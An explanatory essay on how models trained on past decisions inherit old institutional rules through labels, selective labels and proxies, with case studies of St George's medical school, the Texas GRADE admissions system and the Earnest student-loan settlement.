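# How Models Trained on Past Decisions Learn Old Institutional Rules Through Proxies

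## How an old rule gets from a decision record into a model

Banks, universities, employers, courts and hospitals keep records of the decisions they make about people, and many now use those records to train predictive models, which are computer programs that find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. The records contain both facts about the people and the habits of the officials who decided, and a model can learn either. If a bank used to refuse nearly everyone from one part of town, refusals will cluster there in its records, and a model trained on its past approvals will tend to refuse people from that area whether or not they are bad borrowers. An inherited rule is a past decision rule that a model reproduces in this way, usually in altered form.

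Barocas and Selbst (2016), writing for American lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that flawed data can allow algorithms to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", almost always without any programmer choosing it. Nobody writes the old rule into the software, so the source of the discrimination can be hard to find or to explain to a court.

### The decision log and the policy behind it

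A decision log records what an institution knew about each past case (*x*), what it decided (*a*) and, for some cases, what happened afterwards (*y*). In a loan file, *x* might be income and existing debts, *a* the approval or refusal, and *y* whether the borrower repaid. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* treats a history of traffic stops as triples of the same kind, in which *x* describes the driver, the officer and the surroundings, the decision is whether the officer searched the driver, and the outcome is the crime result.

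Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the typical dataset for predictive models records facts and outcomes but not the decisions made in between.

The logging policy is the rule or habit, written or not, that produced the decisions in the log. It can be expressed as P(*a* | *x*), the probability of each decision *a* given the facts of the case *x*. If a lender approves 70 percent of applicants with a certain profile, the probability of approval at that *x* is 0.7. The term comes from research on using a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an automated system that picks an action for each user at random, using probabilities set by its designers, who therefore know the logging policy exactly.

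Liu and colleagues describe institutional decisions as a blend of official policy, priority categories and individual discretion. They cite research on housing vouchers which found that the priority categories mixed old ideas about the "deserving poor" with local ties and health needs, with no formal statement of what the vouchers were meant to achieve. Officials also act on things they never write down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the case of a judge who knows more than the recorded variables, *x*, contain. Two defendants with the same *x* may then have fared differently for a reason that an analyst cannot recover from the log.

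### Four routes into the model

A label is the answer a model is trained to predict for each case. When the label is a past decision, the model learns to copy the policy that produced those decisions (the logging policy), and more data or a better algorithm only makes the copy more accurate. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those rejections may learn to reject women or black applicants. The same can happen with labels that appear to measure outcomes. If managers gave disabled staff worse reviews than their work deserved, a model trained to predict reviews will give similar applicants low ratings, because training treats the reviews as accurate.

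Past decisions can influence a language model that was never trained on them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested software that looks up similar past cases and shows them to the model before it decides. The store held 780 variants of 65 cases under public policies. The experimenters showed the retrieved cases with correct labels, reversed labels, no labels, all-approval labels or all-denial labels. The labels shifted the decisions of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and wrong labels carried over into new cases. A shift towards a wrong label did not always produce a wrong decision, but the experiment shows that an institution can pass on its old rule by keeping past decisions where a model can retrieve them.

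**Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.** A refused loan can never be repaid, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. This problem is called selective labels, and Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017. An older, related problem in medicine is verification bias, the error that arises when only patients whom doctors chose to test have a confirmed diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

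*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that users want to know how likely an outcome is for a given person, but a model trained on the visible outcomes estimates how likely it is for a person whom a human expert had already picked out. For bail, the model estimates the risk of reoffending among people whom judges thought safe to release. If judges were good at spotting danger from things they did not record, the model will underestimate the risk for everyone else.

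Retraining may not fix this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a small case in which a decision-maker scores each person as θ times *x* and accepts anyone with a score of zero or more. Under any positive θ, only people with *x* = 1 are accepted, and all of them turn out well. Refitting the model to those people alone always pushes θ up, until it reaches the highest value allowed. Evidence from the people who were refused might have kept θ lower, but the refitting leaves them out. Testing has the same problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision system the model is supposed to improve on.

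**The decision changes the outcome.** Suppose an employment office gives its best training course to the people it considers hardest to place, and the course works. Its records will then show many of them finding jobs quickly, and a model that leaves out the course will classify such people as needing no help. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) use the example of an employment office to make the general point that anyone learning from such data has to account for the effects of earlier programmes. Many standard methods do not account for these effects; according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), they wrongly assume that decisions and outcomes are statistically independent.

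In such cases, the model learns risk under the old policy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a heart disease model, which predicts heart disease among patients whose hospitals follow particular protocols for tests and drugs. When the policy changes, the prediction becomes outdated. They use Koepke and Robinson's phrase "zombie predictions" for risk scores that stay too high because the training data predate a reform.

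**Past decisions can become model inputs.** Data about a person often include an institution's earlier decisions. An arrest record, for example, partly reflects what someone did and partly where the police were. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, simulate a population in which arrests depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained to predict arrests will still give that person the higher score, which correctly ranks the two people's risk of another arrest but not their risk of committing another crime.

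Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose leaving out a variable if, with the other inputs held fixed, its correlation with the recorded label has the opposite sign to its correlation with the true outcome. They also tested a smaller set of inputs on health data that imitate real patient records. Two models predicted future medical costs, one from 150 variables including past spending and demographics, the other from 128 variables on current health alone. However many places the care programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The remedy is hard to apply because the true outcome is usually missing, so an analyst has to assume the sign of its correlation with the variable. In the crime example, the researchers had to simulate the offences.

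### Proxies and redundant encoding

Officials who want to keep an old rule out of a model often start by deleting the variable the rule used. In many cases this is a protected characteristic, an attribute such as race or sex that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Other columns may still reveal the deleted information by serving as proxies, which are variables that stand in for one the model isn't given. A surname, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity.

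Some proxies are hard to deal with because they are also useful predictors. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission about Evolv, a company whose software estimated which employees would soon quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Evolv removed the variable because American cities are racially segregated, but other firms kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a variable must correlate with race to be worrying, or how useful it must be to be worth keeping. Even if a firm removes distance as a variable, it can still affect the label. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further out and depend on worse transport, that definition counts against them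 however well they work.

Proxies can also serve good purposes. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) discusses the Texas law that guarantees the top tenth of every high school class a place at the state's public universities. The law does not mention race, and it can promote racial diversity only because the high schools are segregated.

Redundant encoding occurs when the remaining variables jointly contain the information that a deleted variable held. In the textbook account, many variables each correlate slightly with race, and as their number grows, the probability of inferring race correctly can approach one. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) therefore expected proxy discrimination to become a greater challenge as models improve and datasets grow.

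Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested the textbook account in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*. Using the records of about 5.2 million American primary care patients who had stated their race, they predicted race first from names and addresses, then with over 1,000 further variables such as diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans. The extra variables added little, and the predictions remained noisy. Real variables overlap heavily, whereas the textbook argument assumes that they are independent and that each adds new information.

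That result weakens the claim that big data always reveals race, but it covers only one kind of data and measures only what medical details add to names and addresses, which are already informative. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models identified race from X-ray images with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They also cite a study of Boston mortgages in which ordinary credit-pricing variables predicted race better than ZIP codes did, which suggests that people can't rely on intuition to identify which columns are proxies.

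A model that can infer an attribute will not necessarily do so, but training favours whatever helps to predict the label. If past decisions depended on race, a model predicting them gains accuracy by inferring race, even roughly, from the available data.

### A worked example

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 past applicants. It refused all 200 who came from one district and approved 560 of the other 800, or 70 percent. The lender trains a model to predict these past decisions, leaving the district out of the data but keeping the branch where each applicant banks. Ninety percent of applicants from the district use the North branch, compared with 10 percent of the others.

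| | North branch | Other branches | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the district | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Applicants from elsewhere | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total applicants | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
| Approved in the past | 56 | 504 | 560 |
| Past approval rate | 22% | 68% | 56% |

Nobody from the district got a loan, so all 56 approvals at the North branch went to people from outside it. The branch is the model's only input, so the model gives every North customer a score of 22 percent and everyone else 68 percent. With a cut-off at 50 percent, it refuses all 260 North customers and approves the other 740.

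The model refuses 180 of the 200 people whom the old rule excluded and approves the other 20, who come from the district but bank elsewhere. It also refuses 80 people whom the rule never targeted, 56 of whom had been approved before. This is a distorted copy, a version of an old rule that works through a proxy and so affects some people the original never targeted and misses some it did. The cut-off distorts the result further by turning rates into certainties. At the other branches, the lender had turned down 216 people from outside the district for individual reasons, and the model approves all of them. Overall, the model agrees with 708 of the 1,000 past decisions. A developer who checked only that figure would see a mediocre model and no sign that it had rebuilt the district rule.

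Since the lender approved nobody from the district and 70 percent of everyone else, the past approval rate in any group of applicants is 0.7 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the group that comes from the district. That share is 69 percent at the North branch and under 3 percent elsewhere. The score is therefore an inverted estimate of how likely an applicant is to live in the district, and a cut-off at 50 percent refuses anyone whose estimated chance of living there is above two in seven.

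A second proxy would help the model copy the district rule more closely. Suppose the application form also lists the applicant's old school, and 90 percent of people from the district but 10 percent of the others went to one particular school. Suppose too that school and branch are unrelated within each of the two populations. The model now refuses only people who both bank at North and went to that school, which is 162 people from the district and 8 from elsewhere. The number of outsiders refused falls from 80 to 8, while the number of people from the district who are not refused rises from 20 to 38, so total departures from the district rule drop from 100 to 46. These figures depend on school and branch being unrelated. If the people who bank at North were exactly the people who went to that school, the second variable would add nothing. Cheng and colleagues point to this kind of overlap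 in real data.

### Rule or real difference

So far the example has left out whether people from the district repay their loans. The lender may have refused them out of prejudice. It may also have noticed, correctly, that a local factory had closed and that defaults there were rising. Any model trained on past decisions raises the question of whether it learned the rule, the real differences the rule tracked, or both.

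Nobody from the district received a loan, so the lender's log has no repayment records for them and can't show whether they were safe or risky borrowers. The log therefore fails one of the standard conditions that Liu and colleagues list for learning from past decisions, which is that every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving each decision.

Using repayment as the label instead changes what the model does but does not fill the gap. Suppose the lender trains on its 560 borrowers, and seven in eight repaid at every branch. The branch then does not help predict repayment, so the model gives all applicants the same good score, including those from the district, and the old rule disappears. That is a correction if the lender had been prejudiced, but a costly mistake if the factory really did close. The model gives the same score in both cases because it applies to the district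 what it learned from people who live elsewhere.

Some economists think the worry about biased records goes too far. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) consider an employer that wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group but has only biased performance reviews to learn from. They argue that it should still train a model on the reviews, as long as these contain some information about who works well, because discarding them would lose that information. The model ranks people within each group, and the employer then corrects for the bias by setting a different threshold for the disadvantaged group.

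The argument is sound, but it requires an employer that knows who belongs to which group and roughly how large the bias is, and records with some signal in them. The lender's log has none for the district. If the lender had approved 40 of the 200 applicants on stricter terms, a model could learn from their repayment histories, but those 40 would be the applicants who had impressed a sceptical loan officer, perhaps for reasons missing from the file. Barocas and Selbst wrote that there is often no obvious way to adjust data produced by past intentional discrimination. The lender could estimate how many applicants from the district would repay by approving some of them at random and tracking their repayments.

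## Admissions programs built to copy the selectors: St George's and Texas

Two universities have built software to repeat their own selectors' decisions. St George's Hospital Medical School in London fitted its program by hand in the 1970s. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used machine learning for its system, GRADE, which ran from 2013 to 2019. The developers of both programs judged them mainly by how closely their decisions matched the selectors'.

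### The St George's program

St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Selectors read the forms and invited about a quarter of the applicants to interview. Roughly 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer, so most rejections came before the interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, thought a computer could do the reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* (2019), he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to mimic them.

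*A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

Franglen also hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors, and a program does apply the same rule to every applicant. But fitting it to a whole panel's grades averages out only the habits that differ between selectors. If most of the panel marked down the same kind of applicant, the program will too.

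The national application form did not ask about race, so the program classified people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. It could have classified a black applicant named Williams who was born in London as "Caucasian" and applied no penalty. IEEE Spectrum, summarising the official investigation, reports that applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. It is hard to judge how much 15 points mattered without the full range of scores.

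Some staff noticed during an internal review that the program used names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

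In its defence, the school told the Commission that it did not know the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed it (Younge, 1995, *Figure it out*). This is hard to reconcile with IEEE Spectrum's account of the internal review. The Commission criticised the many staff who did not know what the program contained, and those who knew but did not report it. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

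### What agreement with past decisions measures

Agreement with past decisions measures how well a program copies them. To find out whether those decisions were good, St George's would have needed to know how applicants fared later, including those it rejected.

Accounts differ on what the St George's figure measures. Lowry and Macpherson describe a correlation between scores and grades, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time, which suggests a count of matching decisions. Both accounts compare the program only with the panel.

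A rough calculation with matching verdicts shows how little the figure reveals. Suppose the panel sees 2,000 applicants, interviews 500 and wrongly refuses 60 because of sex or race. A fair program that fills the same 500 slots, and otherwise thinks exactly as the panel does, will interview those 60 and leave out 60 others. It differs from the panel on 120 decisions, so it scores 94 percent. A program that copies the discrimination perfectly and makes 120 unrelated slips also scores 94 percent. Anyone who then tunes the fair program to agree more closely with the panel will make it discriminate. (A program that refused everybody would score 75 percent.)

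Franglen's assurance may therefore have been accurate, though incomplete. Sixty people are 3 percent of 2,000, too few to change an overall score much. The share of minority applicants affected must have been higher, but nobody could calculate it because the form did not record which applicants belonged to minorities.

Lowry and Macpherson drew a different conclusion from the match, that the program was "merely reflecting" bias "already in the system". The correlation alone does not prove this either, since a penalty Franglen invented himself could have fallen within the remaining 5 to 10 percent. The origin of the rules is better evidence, because Franglen said he had derived them from past admissions. A later study of human selectors at several British medical schools, reported in Times Higher Education's *Skewed selection needs rethink*, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were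 less likely to be accepted than white applicants with equivalent grades, and that surname predicted success better than ethnic origin. If the St George's panel also reacted to names, a program that penalised names closely copied what the panel did.

Lowry and Macpherson rejected the idea that the selectors at St George's were responding to a real difference, such as weak English among doctors trained overseas, because everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of English.

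### A better record than most of its neighbours

St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. Collier and Burke counted the names on final examination lists from 1982 to 1984 and found that 12 percent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. A medical degree takes about five years, so most of those students would have entered in the late 1970s, before the program took over the screening.

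Younge offers clearing as another explanation. This British scheme fills university places still vacant after school examination results come out, and applicants with good enough results could get in that way without having passed the earlier screening. At St George's, 37 percent of non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11 percent of Caucasian entrants. It is unclear how many of these entrants the school had first refused, but the gap suggests that many capable candidates reached it by a route that avoided the program.

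The make-up of the student body was poor evidence about the screening because it also depended on who applied. Lowry and Macpherson point out that a group's share of students means little without its share of applicants. The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form, and the national admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

### How GRADE learned from the Texas committee

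By 2012 the Texas department was receiving almost three times as many PhD applications as in the early 1990s. Giving each application the traditional minimum of two reviews would have taken about 700 hours of faculty time. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe a system that predicts how likely the admissions committee is to accept each applicant. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, using the committee's decisions as labels.

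The inputs included university grades, scores on the GRE (a standard American test for graduate applicants), previous universities, research area, preferred supervisor, residency status and the wording of recommendation letters. The developers left out publications, awards and the identity of the letter writers because they had no reliable way to extract them.

GRADE used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

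Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*)) + λ Σ|*w*|

where *x* is an applicant's file and *y* is +1 for a past admission and −1 for a rejection. The first sum grows when the model's predictions depart from the committee's decisions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty pushes the weight of any input that adds little to exactly zero. Of 427 possible inputs, 58 kept a weight.

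Applicants and their records named 714 different institutions, too many for the model to learn a separate weight for each. Waters and Miikkulainen instead gave every institution a number based on how the committee had treated its earlier applicants. They started from an estimated admission rate of

(α + number admitted) / (α + β + number who applied)

where α and β set a starting guess for places with little or no history. With made-up values of α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, an unknown university starts at 10 percent. One with 20 past applicants and 8 admissions gets 34 percent, and one with 20 applicants and no admissions gets 2 percent. The model used a version of this estimate expressed as log odds, and it became one of the highest-weighted inputs.

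Waters and Miikkulainen call the number a data-driven estimate of a school's reputation or quality, but it is based only on the committee's decisions, not on how students from each school performed. Past decisions entered GRADE twice, as the label and as an input. If earlier committees had undervalued a university, its next applicant would start with a low number.

GRADE also inherited patterns unrelated to prejudice. It predicted lower chances of admission for applicants in machine learning, artificial intelligence and robotics because the department received so many strong applications in those areas. This pattern reflected places and demand between 2009 and 2012, and would go out of date if the department hired more staff in those fields.

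### Accuracy and use

In 2013 the committee admitted 92 of 588 applicants, and GRADE correctly predicted its decision for 87.1 percent of them. Predicting that everyone would be rejected would have been right for 84.4 percent, or about 16 fewer applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen say that the accuracy figure means little. GRADE was more useful at the extremes, where it could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections. The committee's choices in the middle were hard to predict. Human reviewers didn't always agree either. On a five-point scale, their scores were within 0.2 points of each other 50.3 percent of the time, while GRADE came that close to a reviewer on 40 percent of files.

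Reviewers in 2013 could see GRADE's scores while they worked, unlike those in the St George's trial of 1979, so some of the agreement may have come from the committee following the model. The department had run a trial in 2012 in which reviewers did not see the scores, but the 87.1 percent figure comes from 2013.

The scores determined how much attention each applicant got. GRADE rated 27 people as likely admissions, 148 as possible and 413 as likely rejections. Only the middle group automatically got a full review, which took about 20 minutes. For the others, a reviewer spent about a fifth as long checking for factors the model could not account for, such as publications or an unusual home university. Reviewers who agreed with the model could stop there, but those who disagreed had to do a full review and enter their own score, so overruling GRADE took about five times as much work as accepting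 its rating.

Of the 588 applicants, 362 got only a check. The developers estimate that total reviewing time fell from 549 hours to 145. When GRADE and a reviewer disagreed, GRADE's score tended to be too low, and the largest gaps were for applicants whom GRADE rated very low and reviewers rated in the middle. Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that missing information, such as publications, may explain this. The system therefore relied on reviewers making quick checks to catch its worst mistakes.

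### The criticism and the makers' reply

GRADE attracted little attention until 30 November 2020, when Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, criticised it on Twitter. The next day its makers presented it to physicists at the University of Maryland. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that during the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased out GRADE and knew such systems could encode bias. The university gave Texas Standard a different reason, saying the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because the software had become hard to maintain. It added that GRADE had never made admissions decisions.

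Critics told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommendation letters describe women and men differently. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, objected that the model preserved whatever biases the committee had in 2013. He also doubted the human check, because a reviewer who has seen a low score will read the file differently.

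Miikkulainen replied that, as far as the developers could measure, the process "did not add biases". In a separate experiment, they had added gender and ethnic origin as inputs, and the model assigned both a weight of zero. He took this to mean that reviewers had not used them.

The experiment is weaker evidence than that. GRADE's training formula gives a yes-or-no input for a group a weight of zero whenever the number of group members the committee admitted is within λ of the number the rest of the model predicts. Suppose a small ethnic group had 40 applicants, the other inputs predicted six admissions, and the committee admitted three. If λ is 3 or more, the weight is zero, even though the group got half the expected places. Proxies can also close the gap. If most of the group's members attended universities that the committee had marked down before, the other inputs will already predict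 three admissions, and the ethnicity input will get a weight of zero.

The result gave the makers some reason to think that their committee had no rule like St George's flat deduction for all women. Such a deduction would probably have left a gap too large for the penalty to hide, unless other inputs already accounted for it. But the experiment could not rule out bias in the university scores or the letters.

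Abandoning a model does not guarantee every applicant a careful reading. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims note that American admissions offices have long used standardised test scores to divide large applicant pools for review, which brings any bias in the tests into the process. They explored using a learned model to divide the pools instead.

### Fitting by hand and fitting by statistics

Franglen and the Texas developers had the same goal, but the old rule entered their programs differently. The form left out race, so someone at St George's had to decide to infer it, and anyone who looked at the program could see the resulting deduction. The Texas developers supplied ordinary academic information and training set the weights, so nobody there had to make such a decision.

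Statistical fitting has advantages over adjusting rules by hand. The developers could test GRADE on applicants left out of the fitting, and the penalty removed inputs that contributed little, whereas a person may keep any pattern he thinks he has noticed. With only 58 weights left, GRADE was also easy to read. But a positive weight on a university's past admission rate looks reasonable whether or not the committee had judged that university fairly.

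The rule at St George's could be found by reading the program. Checking GRADE for a similar rule would have required comparing the scores of different groups of applicants. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist then at Cornell who studied bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody appeared to have done this.

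## A student lender whose new model was designed to repeat earlier decisions

In July 2025, Massachusetts accused Earnest Operations of breaking consumer law, partly by never comparing its models' effects on different groups. Earnest, founded in 2013, makes and refinances private student loans. It agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to change how it builds and checks its models. The state Attorney General's Office made the allegations in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the court filing that settled the investigation without a lawsuit. Earnest denies all the allegations and signed without admitting anything.

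The state alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate the decisions it had made on refinancing applications.

### How Earnest decided

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015, replacing a borrower's existing loans with a new one. It began making new student loans in 2019 and offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020. Applications generally went through three stages: a "prescreen decline", a "quick decline" and a "risk score". The models' scores served as recommendations on whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate.

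The first two stages also contained knockout rules, fixed criteria that triggered an automatic refusal. Until 30 June 2023, Earnest used one of these rules to refuse every non-citizen without a green card (US permanent residence). It applied the rule at the prescreen, before people submitted a full application, so it never assessed whether they could repay. Earnest turned away Massachusetts applicants for all three products under this rule.

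Underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications, could also change the result. Officially, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve a departure from the model's recommendation, but the state alleges that underwriters overrode the model at their own discretion until 2018, on both approvals and prices. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. Underwriters relied partly on the theory that certain degrees and careers predicted a high income, so someone with a job at a top law firm could get a better rate than the score warranted. A single manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. In internal messages, staff worried about misapplied adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

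Earnest had no written criteria for these exceptions and no set way of recording them, so someone reviewing an approval later might not be able to tell whether the model had recommended it. The decisions from those years reflected both the model and the preferences of whoever handled each file.

### A college's default rate as a stand-in for race

Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights based on what they expected to predict default. Until 13 September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of default on loans associated with each college. Earnest turned the rate into a subscore that counted towards the applicant's total.

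Two people with the same income, debts and payment history could therefore get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had handled their loans. If 12 percent of a college's borrowers default, the other 88 percent receive the same penalty. A college's default rate may still help a lender predict default if people from the same college share circumstances that the file leaves out.

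The rate can stand in for race because colleges differ in racial makeup. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two colleges. Six hundred applicants from the first college and 100 from the second are Black, and only the first college has a high default rate. A penalty for attending that college would affect 600 of the 700 Black applicants (86 percent) but only 400 of the 1,300 others (31 percent). Massachusetts alleges that Earnest's subscore penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, affecting both approvals and loan terms. The filing does not quantify the gap.

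Regulators had objected to the rate before Earnest launched its refinancing product. Federal bank regulators ordered the lender Sallie Mae in 2014 to stop using the rate to target private student loans, according to the advocacy group Protect Borrowers in *This Was Always the Plan but Regulators Shouldn't Accept It*. In a later case, the Justice Department alleged that SouthEast Bank refinanced loans only for graduates of "eligible" colleges, which until April 2021 had to have a default rate below a threshold that management set. The bank agreed to a $1.5 million consent order, as the law firm Hudson Cook reports in *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review Student Lending*.

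SouthEast's threshold was a knockout rule, so the program produced no repayment records for graduates of the excluded colleges. Earnest's subscore only lowered an applicant's total score, so some applicants from high-default colleges could still have qualified and produced repayment records.

### Copying the refinancing decisions

When Earnest started making new student loans in 2019, it had several years of refinancing decisions but no repayment records for the new product. This may be why it copied the refinancing decisions, although the filing gives no reason. Refinancing customers already have student loans and often a job, while many applicants for a new loan haven't finished their studies, so a rule that worked well for refinancing could work badly for new loans.

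It is also unclear how Earnest copied the decisions. It may have trained a model with past decisions as labels, as the Texas developers did, or its staff may have carried over the old scorecard's variables and weights by hand. The state's description of the refinancing model is ambiguous in the same way. The filing alleges that Earnest trained it on "arbitrary, discretionary human selections on particular variables", which could mean only that people picked the inputs. The office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), refers instead to training on discretionary human decisions.

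If Earnest did use past decisions as labels, the new model could have learned the habits that underwriters shared when using their discretion, as with the St George's panel. If several underwriters favoured people with law-firm jobs, the model could learn to give higher scores to people with law degrees. An exception that underwriters once chose to make case by case would then apply automatically to everyone with that degree.

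The college penalty could have survived the removal of the cohort default rate, because decisions made before September 2017 still reflected it. Suppose 400 applicants from high-default colleges had finances just good enough for a loan, so that the subscore alone decided their cases. The lender refused all 300 who applied before it dropped the rate and approved all 100 who applied afterwards. A model trained on all 400 decisions learns that such applicants have a 25 percent chance of approval, and with a cut-off at 50 percent it refuses them all. It can do this without the default rate if another variable, such as the college's rank, picks out the same people. School rank and degree type were among the inputs to Earnest's student loan models, according to the filing. Training only on the 100 later decisions would remove the penalty, but the filing does not include the years of the decisions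 Earnest used.

The effect of the green-card rule would depend on what Earnest did with the people it refused at the prescreen. If it kept them in the training data as refusals, the model could learn to refuse anyone who resembled them, including citizens with a short American credit history. If it left them out, the model would have to score people without green cards using only what it had learned from everyone else. Neither problem would have affected people without green cards until Earnest removed the rule in 2023, because until then the rule refused them before the model could score them.

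None of this shows that the new model inherited the old penalties. The filing contains no model weights, approval rates by race or count of affected applicants, and neither side has published an audit. Earnest may not have known whether the model inherited them either, since the state alleges that the company never tested its models for different effects on different groups.

### What Earnest must now test and record

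The settlement requires Earnest to keep records that would answer many of these questions about its future models.

| Requirement | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Test each underwriting model every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible staff complaint | Gaps between groups in approvals or prices |
| List each model's algorithm, training and test data, parameters and dates of use | Whether past decisions served as labels, which years they came from and how much each input counts |
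| Keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and any repayment history | How often staff override the model, and whether approved borrowers with low scores repay |
| List each knockout rule's criteria, thresholds and dates, and test the rules every year | Which past refusals came from a fixed rule |
| Document underwriters' manual decisions and review them every year | Whether their exceptions favour particular groups |
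| Check that each refusal notice gives the correct reason | How often a variable such as school rank leads to a refusal |

The applicant records would form a nearly complete decision log, with the model's recommendation kept separate from the final decision, but they could not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A gap between groups in the annual tests could come from an inherited rule or from real differences in finances, and an analyst would need the other records to tell which.

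Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons in refusal notices, and an auditor might use those reasons to work out what a model is doing. Massachusetts alleges that Earnest's reasons were sometimes wrong. According to the state, staff picked them from a menu that at times omitted some of the education variables, so they chose another reason when the actual one was missing. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one, and employees then had to explain the refusal without knowing its cause. An auditor who trusted these records would have underestimated how much an applicant's college counted.

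Earnest must keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years, which may not be long enough to trace an inherited rule. If the same limit had applied earlier, the company could have discarded its records of 2016 decisions in 2020, a year after it launched the product whose model allegedly copied them. The separate list of training data has no stated time limit, so it might make up for missing decision records.

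The settlement also bans two inputs, the cohort default rate and school rank, from all current and future models. It requires Earnest to ensure that no underwriting model replicates the green-card rule. The input ban is easy to check from a list of variables, but a model could rebuild the college penalty from other data. The replication ban covers what a model does, whichever variables it uses, but the settlement does not define how similar a model's refusals must be to the old rule's to count as replication.

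Earnest's own policy already required someone to certify in writing to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but the state alleges that the officer never received a certificate. Under the settlement, Earnest had up to eleven months to review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the Attorney General. It must then report annually for three years and hand over raw data on request, but it does not have to publish any of this.

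### The law on disparate impact in late 2026

Much of the case rests on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another. Where the law recognises such claims, a plaintiff can challenge the practice without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, and the lender can defend it by showing a legitimate justification. Such claims suit inherited rules because a model can reproduce a rule without anyone intending it.

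The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 is the main federal law on credit discrimination. For decades its implementing rules, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for most of those rules, removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the amended *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the Act applies to a neutral criterion only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics.

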